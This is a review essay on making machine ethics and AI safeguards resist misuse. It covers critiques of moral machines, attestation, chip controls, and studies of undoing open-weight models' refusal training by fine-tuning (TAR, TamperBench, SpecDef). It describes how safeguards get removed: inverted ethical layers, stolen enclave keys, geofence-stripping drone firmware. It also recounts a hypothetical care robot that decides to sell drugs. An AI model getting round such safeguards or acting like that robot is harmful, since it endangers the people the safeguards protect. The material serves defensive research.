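- Machines that reason about ethics might come to deserve moral consideration themselves, so that people could no longer treat them as tools.
- People who leave moral decisions to machines could lose the skill of making them, and then have to take over in the hardest cases.

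Value imperialism and the loss of skill also make repurposing more dangerous. If a million machines share one set of rules, a single edit at the manufacturer changes them all. If care staff no longer decide for themselves when to press a patient to take medicine, they are less likely to notice that someone has altered how the robot makes that decision. Cave and colleagues conclude that the initial reasons to build ethical machines are good, but not enough unless developers can manage the risks or regulators confine moral reasoning to low-risk settings.

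Charisi and colleagues list who might deliberately create malevolent AI and why, including armies seeking dominance, companies seeking a monopoly, doomsday cults, and even AI safety researchers who want to justify their funding. A list of motives is less useful to a designer than a list of attackers' positions, because a monopolist and a cultist who both hold the weights can make the same changes, and motive mostly affects how much they will spend.

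In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue for leaving ethics out of machines altogether. They define artificial moral agents as robots that reason about moral questions without a person's input at the time, and say that such robots solve no problem that ordinary safety engineering cannot. A sensor stops a lift door from closing on people, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries; neither measure requires a machine that reasons about right and wrong. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study them.

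Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject the idea that a moral robot could prevent its own misuse. In the 2012 film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again, and a moral robot would presumably have refused. They argue that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. A car that won't start for a driver who has been drinking would also strand a woman who has been drinking and is trying to escape a violent partner. If an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, the robot could be criticized for either agreeing or refusing.

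*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight researchers, two of them writing jointly. Erica Neely thinks the wine question depends on the robot's job. A care robot that the person has agreed to should probably refuse, while a robot that simply fetches things should fetch the wine. She agrees that preventing misuse is a bad reason to build moral machines, because people can misuse almost anything, such as a heavy object dropped from a window. Adam Poulsen argues that possible misuse is no reason to stop research. This is persuasive for laboratory work but less so for products, because an inverted ethical layer, unlike a heavy object, computes which outcome is worst for the person it harms.

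Winfield, another of the eight, called the moratorium premature because the only explicitly ethical machines were a handful of laboratory prototypes. That is no longer true of AI in general, since companies now sell language models they have trained on written ethical principles. A moratorium that covered software would take these models off the market.

The claim that safety is enough is hard to defend when a machine has to choose between people. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe three kinds of case: doing nothing would let someone come to harm, one person's safety conflicts with another's, or safety conflicts with a value such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. For example, making a robot nurse safer doesn't settle which patients it should treat when it has too few doses. In such cases they favour a machine that can make moral judgements, provided that handing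 the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. This argument doesn't apply to simple devices such as toasters, which don't face these choices.

Cave and colleagues make a similar distinction. An automated factory may have difficulty detecting a person on the floor, but once it detects one, the rule is simply to shut down. Ethical reasoning becomes useful when situations are too varied for anyone to write a complete rule in advance.

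Simple safety features are also hard to invert. Removing a lawnmower's guard exposes the blade, but it doesn't make the mower steer toward people. If an ethical layer ranks outcomes for a particular person, an adversary could reverse the ranking so that the machine chooses what is worst for that person. Dual use therefore strengthens the case for choosing the simpler design wherever it is adequate, and for asking what an adversary would gain by inverting the robot nurse's ethical layer.

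Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, accepts research but opposes early commercial use. In one thought experiment, a chief executive buys software assistants that run parts of the business according to the executive's own moral views. Human managers have scruples and can object, but assistants built to share the executive's views will not. A regulator could require the assistants to follow publicly approved norms, but Herzog expects sellers to face pressure to give customers what they want. In that case, the executive would not need to remove a safeguard, because the seller would already have built the assistants to follow the executive's views.

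### Responsibility for foreseeable military use

Trusilo and Danks argue that makers of civilian AI cannot ignore armies when deciding whom to defend against just because they never meant to supply them. In their view, people are responsible for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen, as well as those they intended. Someone whose breathing rate triggers a hidden machine that kills a stranger is not to blame, because they could not have foreseen the death. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head is to blame for the injury, even if they refused to think about where the rock would land.

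Trusilo and Danks then argue that the use of civilian AI in conflict is plainly foreseeable, because it already happens. The defence software company Palantir showed a battlefield assistant that suggested courses of action to its operator. The assistant ran on a tuned version of an openly released language model from the research group EleutherAI, and nothing suggests that EleutherAI designed the model for war. Trusilo and Danks also expect civilian AI to be used in logistics, intelligence work, disinformation campaigns and other hostile acts short of war. Makers also have a practical reason to care, since a civilian system that an army relies on may become a lawful target.

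Trusilo and Danks answer the objection that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for an assault. They argue that AI differs from earlier technologies because it improves so many others at once, and that a maker can often make harmful uses harder even if it cannot prevent them.

Foreseeability alone does not answer the objection. A company that sells millions of hammers can be almost certain that someone will commit an assault with one. A general-purpose language model makes the problem worse, because its maker can foresee nearly any use that involves text, including war planning. Trusilo and Danks admit that they have no precise definition of "reasonable" but say they do not need one, since conflict use is so clearly foreseeable. Clear foreseeability is enough to show that makers bear some responsibility, but not how much or for which uses.

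How much the product adds to the harm is a better guide. An attacker without a hammer can pick up a brick, so the hammer's manufacturer has added very little. Trusilo and Danks propose a test that could measure this for AI, though they intend it for finding risks. Novices and experts use the system to attempt the same task. For instance, college students and experienced military commanders might each plan an operation. If the system helps the students perform nearly as well as the commanders, it has added a lot.

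A workable standard for a general-purpose system would then count a use as foreseeable only if the maker's staff could have described it before release and had evidence for it. This is narrower than "anything someone might do with it". The evidence might be that customers already use similar products that way, that the system does the task well in tests, or that adapting it takes little work. Since Palantir's demonstration, any maker of a capable language model can foresee a battlefield assistant, though not a particular strike on a particular day. It is less clear whether EleutherAI could have foreseen such an assistant, because it released its model before the demonstration.

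A military use can be foreseeable without being wrong. Ukraine has used Clearview AI's commercial face recognition to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators, and a maker might be willing to take responsibility for that. The maker still has to decide which foreseeable uses to exclude, and then which positions a safeguard has to cover.

Trusilo and Danks suggest that makers can reduce or even remove their responsibility by testing what the system adds, marking the weights so that investigators can trace a model to its maker, and monitoring for conflict-related use. Monitoring works while the maker runs the model on its own servers, but the maker of an open-weight model usually cannot see what people do with their copies. As Trusilo and Danks acknowledge, a mark helps only if an investigator gets hold of the model. If a maker only marks the weights before releasing them, misuse becomes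 easier to trace but no harder to carry out, which is a weak basis for saying that the maker is no longer responsible.

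## Fixing the rules in a machine's software and hardware

A designer can make a machine's rules harder to change by moving them from an ordinary program to the operating system, and then to the processor. Each step also concentrates power in whoever can still approve changes.

### Ethics in the operating system

*Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) opens with a story set in 2084. A hospital company adds an empathy module to its robots that care for dying patients. One robot looks after a man with leukaemia whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets when he dies. The robot comes across a television drama about a dying chemistry teacher who sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and it decides to do the same. The company had approved the module because it saw no ethical risk, and nobody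 had tampered with the robot. In a second example, terrorists steal a NATO robot and remove its ethics software, which sits on top of the operating system.

To prevent both outcomes, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want every robot's operating system to include an ethical substrate, a layer between all the decision-making software and the robot's sensors and motors. No program could move the robot without going through this layer. Ideally, the layer would also check every program that someone adds, updates or deletes.

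The check relies on logic. Each module carries a formal description of what it knows and what it treats as obligatory, optional or forbidden. The substrate combines these descriptions with the robot's own knowledge and searches for a contradiction. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord demonstrated this on a simplified version of the drug story, using a logic in which obligations pass from an act to whatever that act requires:

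if p ⇒ q, then Ob(p) ⇒ Ob(q)

Here Ob(p) means that p is obligatory. The robot has the following information:

- The empathy module makes it obligatory to take care of the patient's needs.
- Another module reports that the patient needs money.
- To meet that need the robot must give money, so it must first have some.
- It can get money only by selling drugs or through legal work, and no legal work is open to it.
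- Selling drugs is illegal, and the designers have forbidden illegal acts.

The first obligation passes down the chain until an illegal act becomes obligatory, which contradicts the ban. An automated theorem prover found the contradiction. Checking the two modules separately would have missed it, because neither causes a problem on its own.

The method depends on accurate descriptions of the modules. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow a module to work in any way, even as a neural network, but they do not show how to get a reliable description of one. A dishonest supplier could also leave out an awkward obligation.

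The stolen robot is a harder case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord stipulate that the thieves could not easily re-engineer a robot with an ethical substrate, but do not demonstrate it. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* similarly defines the substrate as a part that nobody can remove or modify, but this definition does not prevent anyone from doing so. A thief with full access could edit the list of forbidden acts or install a different operating system.

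How hard it is to remove an ethical substrate depends on what else stops working without it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare the problem to speed limiters in cars, which many owners can disable with instructions from the internet and still have a car that drives just as well. A substrate that also handled balance or motor control would be harder to remove, but it would also make the robot harder to repair. The idea remains untested as a protection. Their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots, so they built an ethics system that a robot consults when a situation seems ethically charged, which they acknowledge falls short of their own requirement.

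### What a formal proof covers

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want engineers to prove mathematically that the substrate works, although they note that very few people are trained to do this. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Alan Winfield and colleagues have produced such proofs for small ethical programs, but they proved less than this might suggest.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* placed a robot, two people and a hole on a five-by-five grid. The paper could not prove that the people would never fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. One of the two people fell into the hole about 72% of the time. The paper proved that if the robot believed someone was in danger and had a safe path to that person, it never later believed that the person had fallen.

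They then checked the ethical layer without the grid. The checking software gave the layer four abstract actions and tried every combination of four bad outcomes for each, a total of 65,536 cases. In every case, the layer chose an action it expected to put a person in the hole only when it expected the same of all the other actions. This result holds whatever the robot's simulator predicts, but it does not show that the predictions are right. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, likewise prove only that their agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs", so a robot working from false information can satisfy the theorem and still do harm.

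In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified the ethical reasoning of a working robot, which they say had not been done before. The robot's rules were a version of Asimov's three laws. In one trial, a second robot, playing a human, set off towards a dangerous object and ordered the first robot to walk there too. The first robot blocked the second, then obeyed the order at its own risk.

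Software translated the robot's decision rules directly into the checker's format, so the team didn't have to rewrite them by hand and risk proving something about a faulty copy. When the robot had two plans, each proof took under a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three plans, the team gave up on the proof after a week. They then added assumptions, such as that plan A is safer than C if A is safer than B and B is safer than C. With these assumptions, each proof took 64 to 76 hours and covered 1.7 million states.

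Charisi and colleagues consider full verification unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because of this growth and partly because such systems contain parts, such as learned ones, that do not work by explicit logic. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, a 2026 paper on robot arms, raises the same concern about scale. Researchers have continued to extend the method. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites logical checks of a loan-prediction system and an autonomous drone, and proposes verifying an AI system's ethics throughout its development.

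A proof applies only to the program that the checker examined. If someone edits Bremner and colleagues' robot to prefer plans that bring the human closer to danger, the proof is still correct, but it describes a program that is no longer on the robot. Checking the altered program would reveal that it violates the first law, but the person who made the change has no reason to check it. The same tools could even prove that a robot with reversed preferences always picks the most harmful plan.

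Bremner and colleagues describe a monitor that watches a robot in use and reacts when the world stops matching the assumptions behind the proof that verified its program. The monitor helps with unforeseen situations, but it does not show that the robot is still running that program.

### Checking which program is running

Vanderelst and Winfield suggested that a robot could connect to a secure server to authenticate its ethical rules, and that a failed check would disable it. They gave no design. Engineers can now build one from parts that phones and cloud servers already use:

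1. **Secure boot.** At the factory, the maker stores a key in the processor along with a first piece of code that nobody can rewrite. When the robot starts, this code checks that the maker has digitally signed the next piece of software, which checks the piece after it, and so on. If someone has altered the ethical layer, its signature no longer fits and the robot won't start.
2. **A protected area.** The processor runs the ethical layer in a section of memory that it encrypts and isolates, so that even the operating system cannot read or change it.
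3. **A measurement.** As the layer loads, the processor calculates a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint of the code. Adding a single minus sign produces a different fingerprint.
4. **A signed report.** The server sends the robot a random number. The processor signs a report containing this number and the fingerprint, using a secret key that should never leave the chip. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report.
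5. **A remote check.** The server verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. If they match, it sends permission to operate for a limited time.

The last three steps make up attestation. Together with a formal proof, attestation can give a buyer good evidence that the verified program is the one that started on the robot. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the protected area, an up-to-date record of approved software, and trust in the chip manufacturer. The fingerprint describes the software at launch, so it may not change if an attacker later exploits a bug in approved software.

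Secure boot prevents owners from running their own software, and many have good reasons to want to. A hospital may need to fix a fault after the manufacturer has gone out of business, or to adapt a robot to a patient the designers never considered. Attestation can be less restrictive. A maker could let the owner install anything, while the robot reports that it no longer runs the approved version. A hospital could then keep the robot away from patients, while a hobbyist could still use it in a workshop. If the robot has detailed models of what upsets a patient, the maker might erase them when the owner unlocks the device, so that people could repair the machine without gaining access to its most dangerous part.

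This compromise protects only people who ask for a report. A relative who secretly alters a care robot at home will not ask for one, and the patient may not know how to. The maker of such a robot has to choose between letting the owner modify it and protecting the person it looks after.

Remote checks also fail when a robot loses its connection. That should not make a driverless car stop in a tunnel or a care robot freeze while lifting someone. A permission that lasts a day would cover most outages, but a robot that fails its check could then keep running for up to a day. A better rule might let a robot without fresh permission safely finish what it is doing and then accept only basic tasks.

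An attack on the server can also disable every machine that depends on it. Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine's military intelligence service broke into the software that Russian forces used to adapt civilian drones. Servers for identifying friendly drones stopped working, and Russian troops reportedly lost access to their aircraft. The report relies on one side in the war, but a hospital whose robots depend on the manufacturer's server could lose them all in a similar attack.

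### Attesting that a model uses its safeguards

Attestation can also help customers of online AI services, who otherwise have to take a company's word for its safeguards. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets developers prove, without revealing their own instructions to the model, that a published filter checked a particular answer.

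The filter runs in a protected area on Amazon's servers and handles all of the AI agent's input and output. For each answer, the processor signs a report containing the filter's fingerprint and a hash of the question and answer. The user can check the report without contacting the developer. In tests, the researchers altered the filter's code 10 times, the report 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the check detected every change.

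Generating an answer took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and producing the report added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, while an ordinary server able to run the agent typically costs about $0.01. A business could probably afford this for medical or legal advice, though perhaps not for a free chatbot.

Jin and colleagues warn that their proof does not establish safety. One of their filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe material in their test. A dishonest developer can also study the published filter and find harmful answers that pass it. The researchers simulated attacks using simple edits, and they assumed that Amazon would measure the software honestly and protect the keys.

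*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to safety tests. An auditor runs the tests on a model inside a protected area and publishes the signed results in a public register. Users can later verify that they are using the model that passed. This could make an inversion test more useful to a buyer, because a good result would apply to an identifiable version of the machine, although the result would still be subject to every weakness of the test.

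### Chips that enforce terms of use

Some researchers want to build the checks into the chips that run large AI models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would verify claims about how someone uses the chip, and its software could also enforce rules, such as keeping the chip in an approved region or limiting how much computing goes into training a model.

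*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that if inspectors only need to verify the chip's past use, the enclosure only has to show traces of tampering, so that nobody can alter many chips unnoticed. If the chip has to obey rules in future, the enclosure must be able to make it unusable before an attacker gets in. Permanent shutdown would strongly deter tampering with a stolen data-centre chip. But in a robot, a hard knock could trigger the shutdown by mistake and leave a patient without help.

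*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a simpler measure called offline licensing, in which a chip needs a licence to operate. A company could decline to renew the licence of a customer who broke its terms. This would not require detecting harmful use inside the chip, but someone would still have to detect it another way and decide to act.

These mechanisms are much better suited to checking measurable facts than to making ethical judgements. A chip can count its own calculations, but the same calculations might be used to plan a famine relief operation or an attack. To enforce ethical rules, a guarantee processor would probably have to require an approved model or filter, so enforcement would still depend on the quality of that software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also says that several technical problems remain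 unsolved.

In the United States, location checks have advanced further than other hardware checks. The proposed Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said that representatives of the chipmaker Nvidia had told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing. In November 2026, senators were considering this bill and two others for the annual defence act.

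The Chip Security Act might not change the chips at all, because the version a House committee passed in March counts periodic inspections of the customer's site as a security mechanism (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company could move smuggled chips before an inspection it knew was coming.

### When the adversary owns the machine

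A protected area works best when the person it restrains has no physical access to the hardware. The developer in Jin and colleagues' work rents a server in Amazon's building and cannot open it, whereas a robot's owner can take the robot apart and spend as long as necessary doing so.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported extracting secret signing keys from the protected areas of server processors. They needed equipment costing less than $1,000 and physical access to the machine. Anyone with such a key can run unapproved software and still pass the remote check by signing a report that describes approved software. Extracting the keys took expert knowledge, but people without that knowledge could use a stolen key. Makers can limit the damage by giving each device its own key and cancelling any key they know is stolen.

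Ansari (2026) is similarly cautious in *Beyond Training*, which rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models while they run. Ansari found that 15 rest on technology that major providers already use, but this readiness assumes a cooperative operator and users of low to medium capability. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system itself. The ratings are expert judgements, not test results. A second rater checked seven of them, agreeing on five and giving ratings one step more cautious on the other two. The ratings cover large commercial providers, and a device in its owner's hands is probably harder to protect.

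A robot's motors respond to electrical signals, so an owner may be able to get around a secure processor by replacing the whole control computer, along with its secure boot and signed reports. The maker can make this harder by fitting motors and sensors that respond only to a computer with the right key, but the owner can replace those too. The new computer won't have the original software, which matters little to someone who only wants a moving machine but makes the swap useless to someone who wants the care robot's model of its patient.

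Weapons makers can buy a drone's computer off the shelf. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) describes a Russian Molniya drone that carried a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer from Nvidia. It reports that the drone chose its own target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A safeguard in another company's drone software would not have prevented this attack.

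### Flight limits on civilian drones

Civilian drones offer the best evidence of what happens to built-in rules when many people want to remove them. The Chinese manufacturer DJI introduced geofencing in 2013. As Fortune (2015) explained, the drone compared its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot when it came near one, and would not fly into it. Like an ethical layer, this system checks a proposed movement against written rules and can override the operator. Its rules are much simpler, though, and DJI meant them to prevent pilots' mistakes, not to withstand an army's attempts to remove them.

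In April 2022, DJI also suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine, telling Fortune (2022) that it wanted to help ensure nobody used its drones in combat. Both sides kept getting the drones through third parties.

In July 2023, a group called Russian Hackers for the Front released 1001, replacement software for the DJI Mavic 3. Shakirov writes in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that it removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, and switched off the signal that lets others identify the drone. The group later adapted it to other models. By August 2024, more than 400 service centres were installing it.

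| Date | Drones modified, according to the developers |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | 90,000, passing 100,000 on 16 August |
| March 2025 | 200,000 |
| End of May 2025 | 250,000 |

Nobody outside the group has verified these totals, and the military analyst Sam Bendett has questioned them. Shakirov finds them plausible because they imply only one or two drones a day at each centre. Even if the true number is a tenth of the claim, thousands of people used a modification that a small group had developed. Developing it took expertise, but users only had to take their drones to a service centre.

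The group then wanted to keep its own software, 1001, from civilians and Ukrainians, so it supplied the centres with special laptops that received updates from its servers. Copies reportedly leaked anyway. In July 2025, unknown attackers broke into the servers, put false messages on the laptops and shut the system down. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the developers told operators to disconnect their laptops as a precaution. Shakirov estimates that the pause could have held up 500 to 560 drones a day. Drones that already had the software kept it, so the attack slowed further conversions without restoring any limits.

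### Who can approve a change

DJI (2025) says that on 13 January 2025 it began turning the no-fly zones on most of its consumer and professional drones in the United States into warnings, which pilots can ignore. It had started doing the same in Europe a year earlier. DJI argued that regulators now publish their own maps, that drones broadcast an identity signal which helps the authorities enforce the rules, and that the operator bears final responsibility.

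This is a reasonable position for a company that introduced the limits voluntarily. It also shows that a lock achieves little once the maker no longer wants the rule. DJI only had to publish an update, whereas the Russian developers had to convert drones one at a time. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) points out that the change also covers drones under 250 grams, whose pilots can turn off the identity signal. A DJI drone of that size had damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles the week before, so the old limits had not stopped every dangerous flight.

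Outsiders can also take over the power to update machines. Antipov (2026) reports in *Дронам едва не промыли мозги. Хакеры захватили инфраструктуру CubePilot* that in July 2026 hackers seized the infrastructure of CubePilot, a maker of drone flight controllers. Governments can block updates too. DroneDJ describes US rules on foreign equipment that, read strictly, could have barred DJI from sending security fixes to drones it had already sold. The authorities issued a waiver after critics warned that many drones could be left permanently unpatched.

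*Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* proposes that a central public authority issue ethics modules for different activities, and that a robot lose any ability for which it has no valid module. For example, a robot without the local gun-law module could not use its gun. Manufacturers would no longer decide the rules, but whoever controlled the authority could rewrite the ethics of every robot in the country, or switch them all off.

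Splitting the power to approve new versions seems safer. The robot could accept a new version only if the maker, a regulator and an independent laboratory had all signed it. A thief would then have to steal three keys, and a dishonest manufacturer would need the other two signers to cooperate. Urgent repairs would take longer, and this would offer little protection in a country where the government can give orders to all three. The maker could also publish the fingerprint of every approved version and build robots that reject any version not on the list. A government could still force the release of a version with inverted rules, but outsiders would see that a new version existed and could demand to inspect it.

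## Making released model weights resist alteration

Secure boot and attestation protect a model only while it stays on hardware that performs the checks. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on an ordinary server without them, so a safeguard stays with the model only if it is built into the weights. Tamper resistance is the usual term for how much effort it takes to remove such a safeguard while keeping the model useful.

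Tamper resistance helps protect only the rules that training has put into the weights. The owner can still delete a robot's separate ethical layer, or a filter that checks a chatbot's answers, without retraining anything.

### Why refusals come out again

Training changes a model's weights slightly after each batch of examples, and each change is called an update, or step. Nothing in the file of trained weights prevents further updates, so anyone who has it can reverse the refusal training by fine-tuning the model to comply.

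Refusal training can usually be reversed quickly because it changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

Ji and colleagues, who compared an aligned model to a stretched spring, also derived a rule for how strongly it springs back. They treat a model as a device for compressing text, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. When someone trains the model on a little new data, its fit to each older dataset gets worse, in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

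F ∝ |D| × Δ

Here |D| is the size of an older dataset, Δ is how far the model moves away from it, and F is the strength of the disturbance, which is the same for every dataset. If the original training text is 10,000 times larger than the set of safety examples, a small disturbance moves the model about 10,000 times as far from its safety training as from its general knowledge of language.

The derivation relies on heavy simplifications, such as assuming a particular statistical distribution for the text, so it explains the direction of the drift better than it predicts the size. Ji and colleagues also compared three versions of a small model, originally trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The versions with more original training lost their good behaviour faster at first. If larger models follow the same pattern, refusals will get easier to remove as developers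 train on more text.

### Recovery time

The standard measure of tamper resistance is recovery time, the number of training updates needed to restore a blocked behaviour. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it for a particular attack as

τ = the smallest t at which the average error after t updates is ε or less

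The error is the model's error on the blocked task, and ε is the level at which the tester counts the behaviour as restored. The measured recovery time depends on the attack, including how large each update is and which weights it changes. A safeguard's real recovery time is therefore the shortest that any realistic adversary could achieve. If a developer tries one attack and it takes 1,000 updates, a different attack may still take fewer.

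Updates also vary in size. In the main test in *Deep Ignorance*, each update used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, whereas Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used four multiple-choice questions per update. The number of updates means little without the amount of data in each, and it leaves out the cost of obtaining the data, which can be much larger than the cost of computing.

### Training a model to resist change

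Developers can train a model so that later training has less effect. An early example of this strategy is TAR (tampering attack resistance). The developer repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack on the model, measures how much of the blocked behaviour returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack restores less of it. The developer also does other training at the same time to keep the model useful.

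TAR has done poorly in independent tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked a TAR-protected version of Meta's Llama 3 8B released by TAR's developers. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score they could produce from 0.88 to 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1. But before any attack, the protected model scored about 18% on a broad exam, compared with about 45% for the unprotected one. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it slightly reduced average harmfulness after attacks for one model and made no difference for the other two.

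Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured recovery time directly in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They tried five learning rates, which control the size of each update. At the lowest rate, a TAR model had not regained its blocked knowledge after 510 steps. At the other four, it recovered after an average of 66 to 126 steps, compared with 10 to 30 for an unprotected model that started with more knowledge. TAR slowed the attack, but an adversary can choose the learning rate, and 126 steps is a very short training run.

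### What outside testers find

Developers of these defences have rarely used the same tests, which makes their claims hard to compare. TamperBench is meant to fix this with one set of attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues used it to test 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. These included fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on innocent ones, and changing a model's internal state while it runs. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's exam score by no more than 10%.

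Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. The score reflects whether an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. The limit on lost usefulness matters because an answer can be convincing without being correct. Without that limit, one attack produced a version of Qwen3 8B that looked very harmful, but its exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it would probably be a poor assistant to anyone, including a criminal.

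The 10% limit also favours TAR, because Hossain and colleagues measured it from each model's own starting point, and the TAR model had lost more than half its exam score before they began. A buyer comparing defences would want to see both that earlier loss and the loss measured against the limit.

The most damaging attack overall was the worst one for 14 of the 21 models, so a developer who defended against it alone would have missed the worst attack on the other seven. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave worst scores of 0.88 and 0.93, which suggests that size alone offers no protection.

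Hossain and colleagues also cite a review led by the researcher Stephen Casper. According to the review, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best ones last several hundred. A later version, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), reports that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone state-of-the-art methods within dozens of steps.

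The gap can arise without dishonesty, because developers tend to test a defence against attacks like those they had in mind when they built it, while outsiders look for whatever works. Searching more attack settings can lower the estimate of recovery time but never raise it. A buyer should give a developer's own figure little weight unless it comes with such a search, preferably by someone who wants to break the defence.

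The same defences do better against weak attacks. In one test, Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training examples harmful. A defence called Booster, after some tuning, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score reached at least 0.82 with every version of the defences in this test.

### The limits of slowing training down

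Rosati, Zeng and colleagues published a theoretical explanation of these failures in February 2026. They describe such defences as attempts to control how fast training converges, meaning how many steps it takes to reach the adversary's goal.

Training is a little like walking downhill in fog. Each update is a step in the steepest downward direction, and the curvature of the ground, L, measures how abruptly the slope can change. Where the curvature is high, a long step can land on the opposite side of the valley, higher than it started, so the walker has to take short steps. For ordinary gradient descent, the simplest training method, the number of steps k that guarantees success in the worst case is roughly

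k ≥ (L × d)² / ε²

The distance d is how far the released weights are from the ones the adversary wants, and ε is how flat the loss surface must be before the adversary stops. Doubling L quadruples the bound. However, the bound is a number of steps that is always enough, and an attack may succeed much sooner. Under more favourable conditions, and with the best method of this type, the bound grows only with the square root of L. Doubling L then adds about 40% to the bound, and a defender would have to raise L a hundredfold to raise the bound tenfold.

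Increasing d is another option under the formula, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues think this is unpromising. A pretrained model is already close to the weights it needs for most tasks, which is why fine-tuning takes so little compute. The researchers therefore concentrate on L.

A defence called SpecDef makes the curvature much higher by rescaling some of a model's weights and adding others that cancel the effect, so the model gives the same answers as before. Applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model takes less than 15 seconds, and exam scores changed by no more than about one point. At a high enough setting, every attempt to restore blocked knowledge by ordinary fine-tuning broke the model instead.

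Rosati, Zeng and colleagues then proved that an informed adversary can undo SpecDef, and a broad class of similar defences, with effort that grows linearly with the size of the model. SpecDef relies on rewriting the weights without changing the model's behaviour, and anyone else who has the file can do the same to reverse it. On a small model, undoing SpecDef at three strengths, each ten times the last, required a model about 4, 6 and 10 times as large, so making the defence a hundred times stronger made the adversary's model only about two and a half times as large.

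A tenfold increase could stop a hobbyist from altering a very large model at home, but it would not stop an army. The proof assumes certain common types of network and applies only to defences that work by slowing training down. A developer who offers such a defence as protection against a state should therefore have to explain why the proof does not apply.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish preventing accidents (the safety regime) from stopping adversaries (the security regime). For example, a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own letters might weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Because nobody at the clinic is trying to defeat the safeguard, a defence that an expert could remove may still be good enough. SpecDef suits the clinic poorly, however, because it blocks all fine-tuning, including the training on letters. A defence that blocked only harmful training would be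 much more useful, but the researchers leave that to future work.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The other main strategy is to keep the model from ever learning the harmful material. Removing it afterwards, known as unlearning, has a poor record. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning tends to hide hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back.

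O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether filtering the original training data works better. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used harmless biology questions related to biological threats as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

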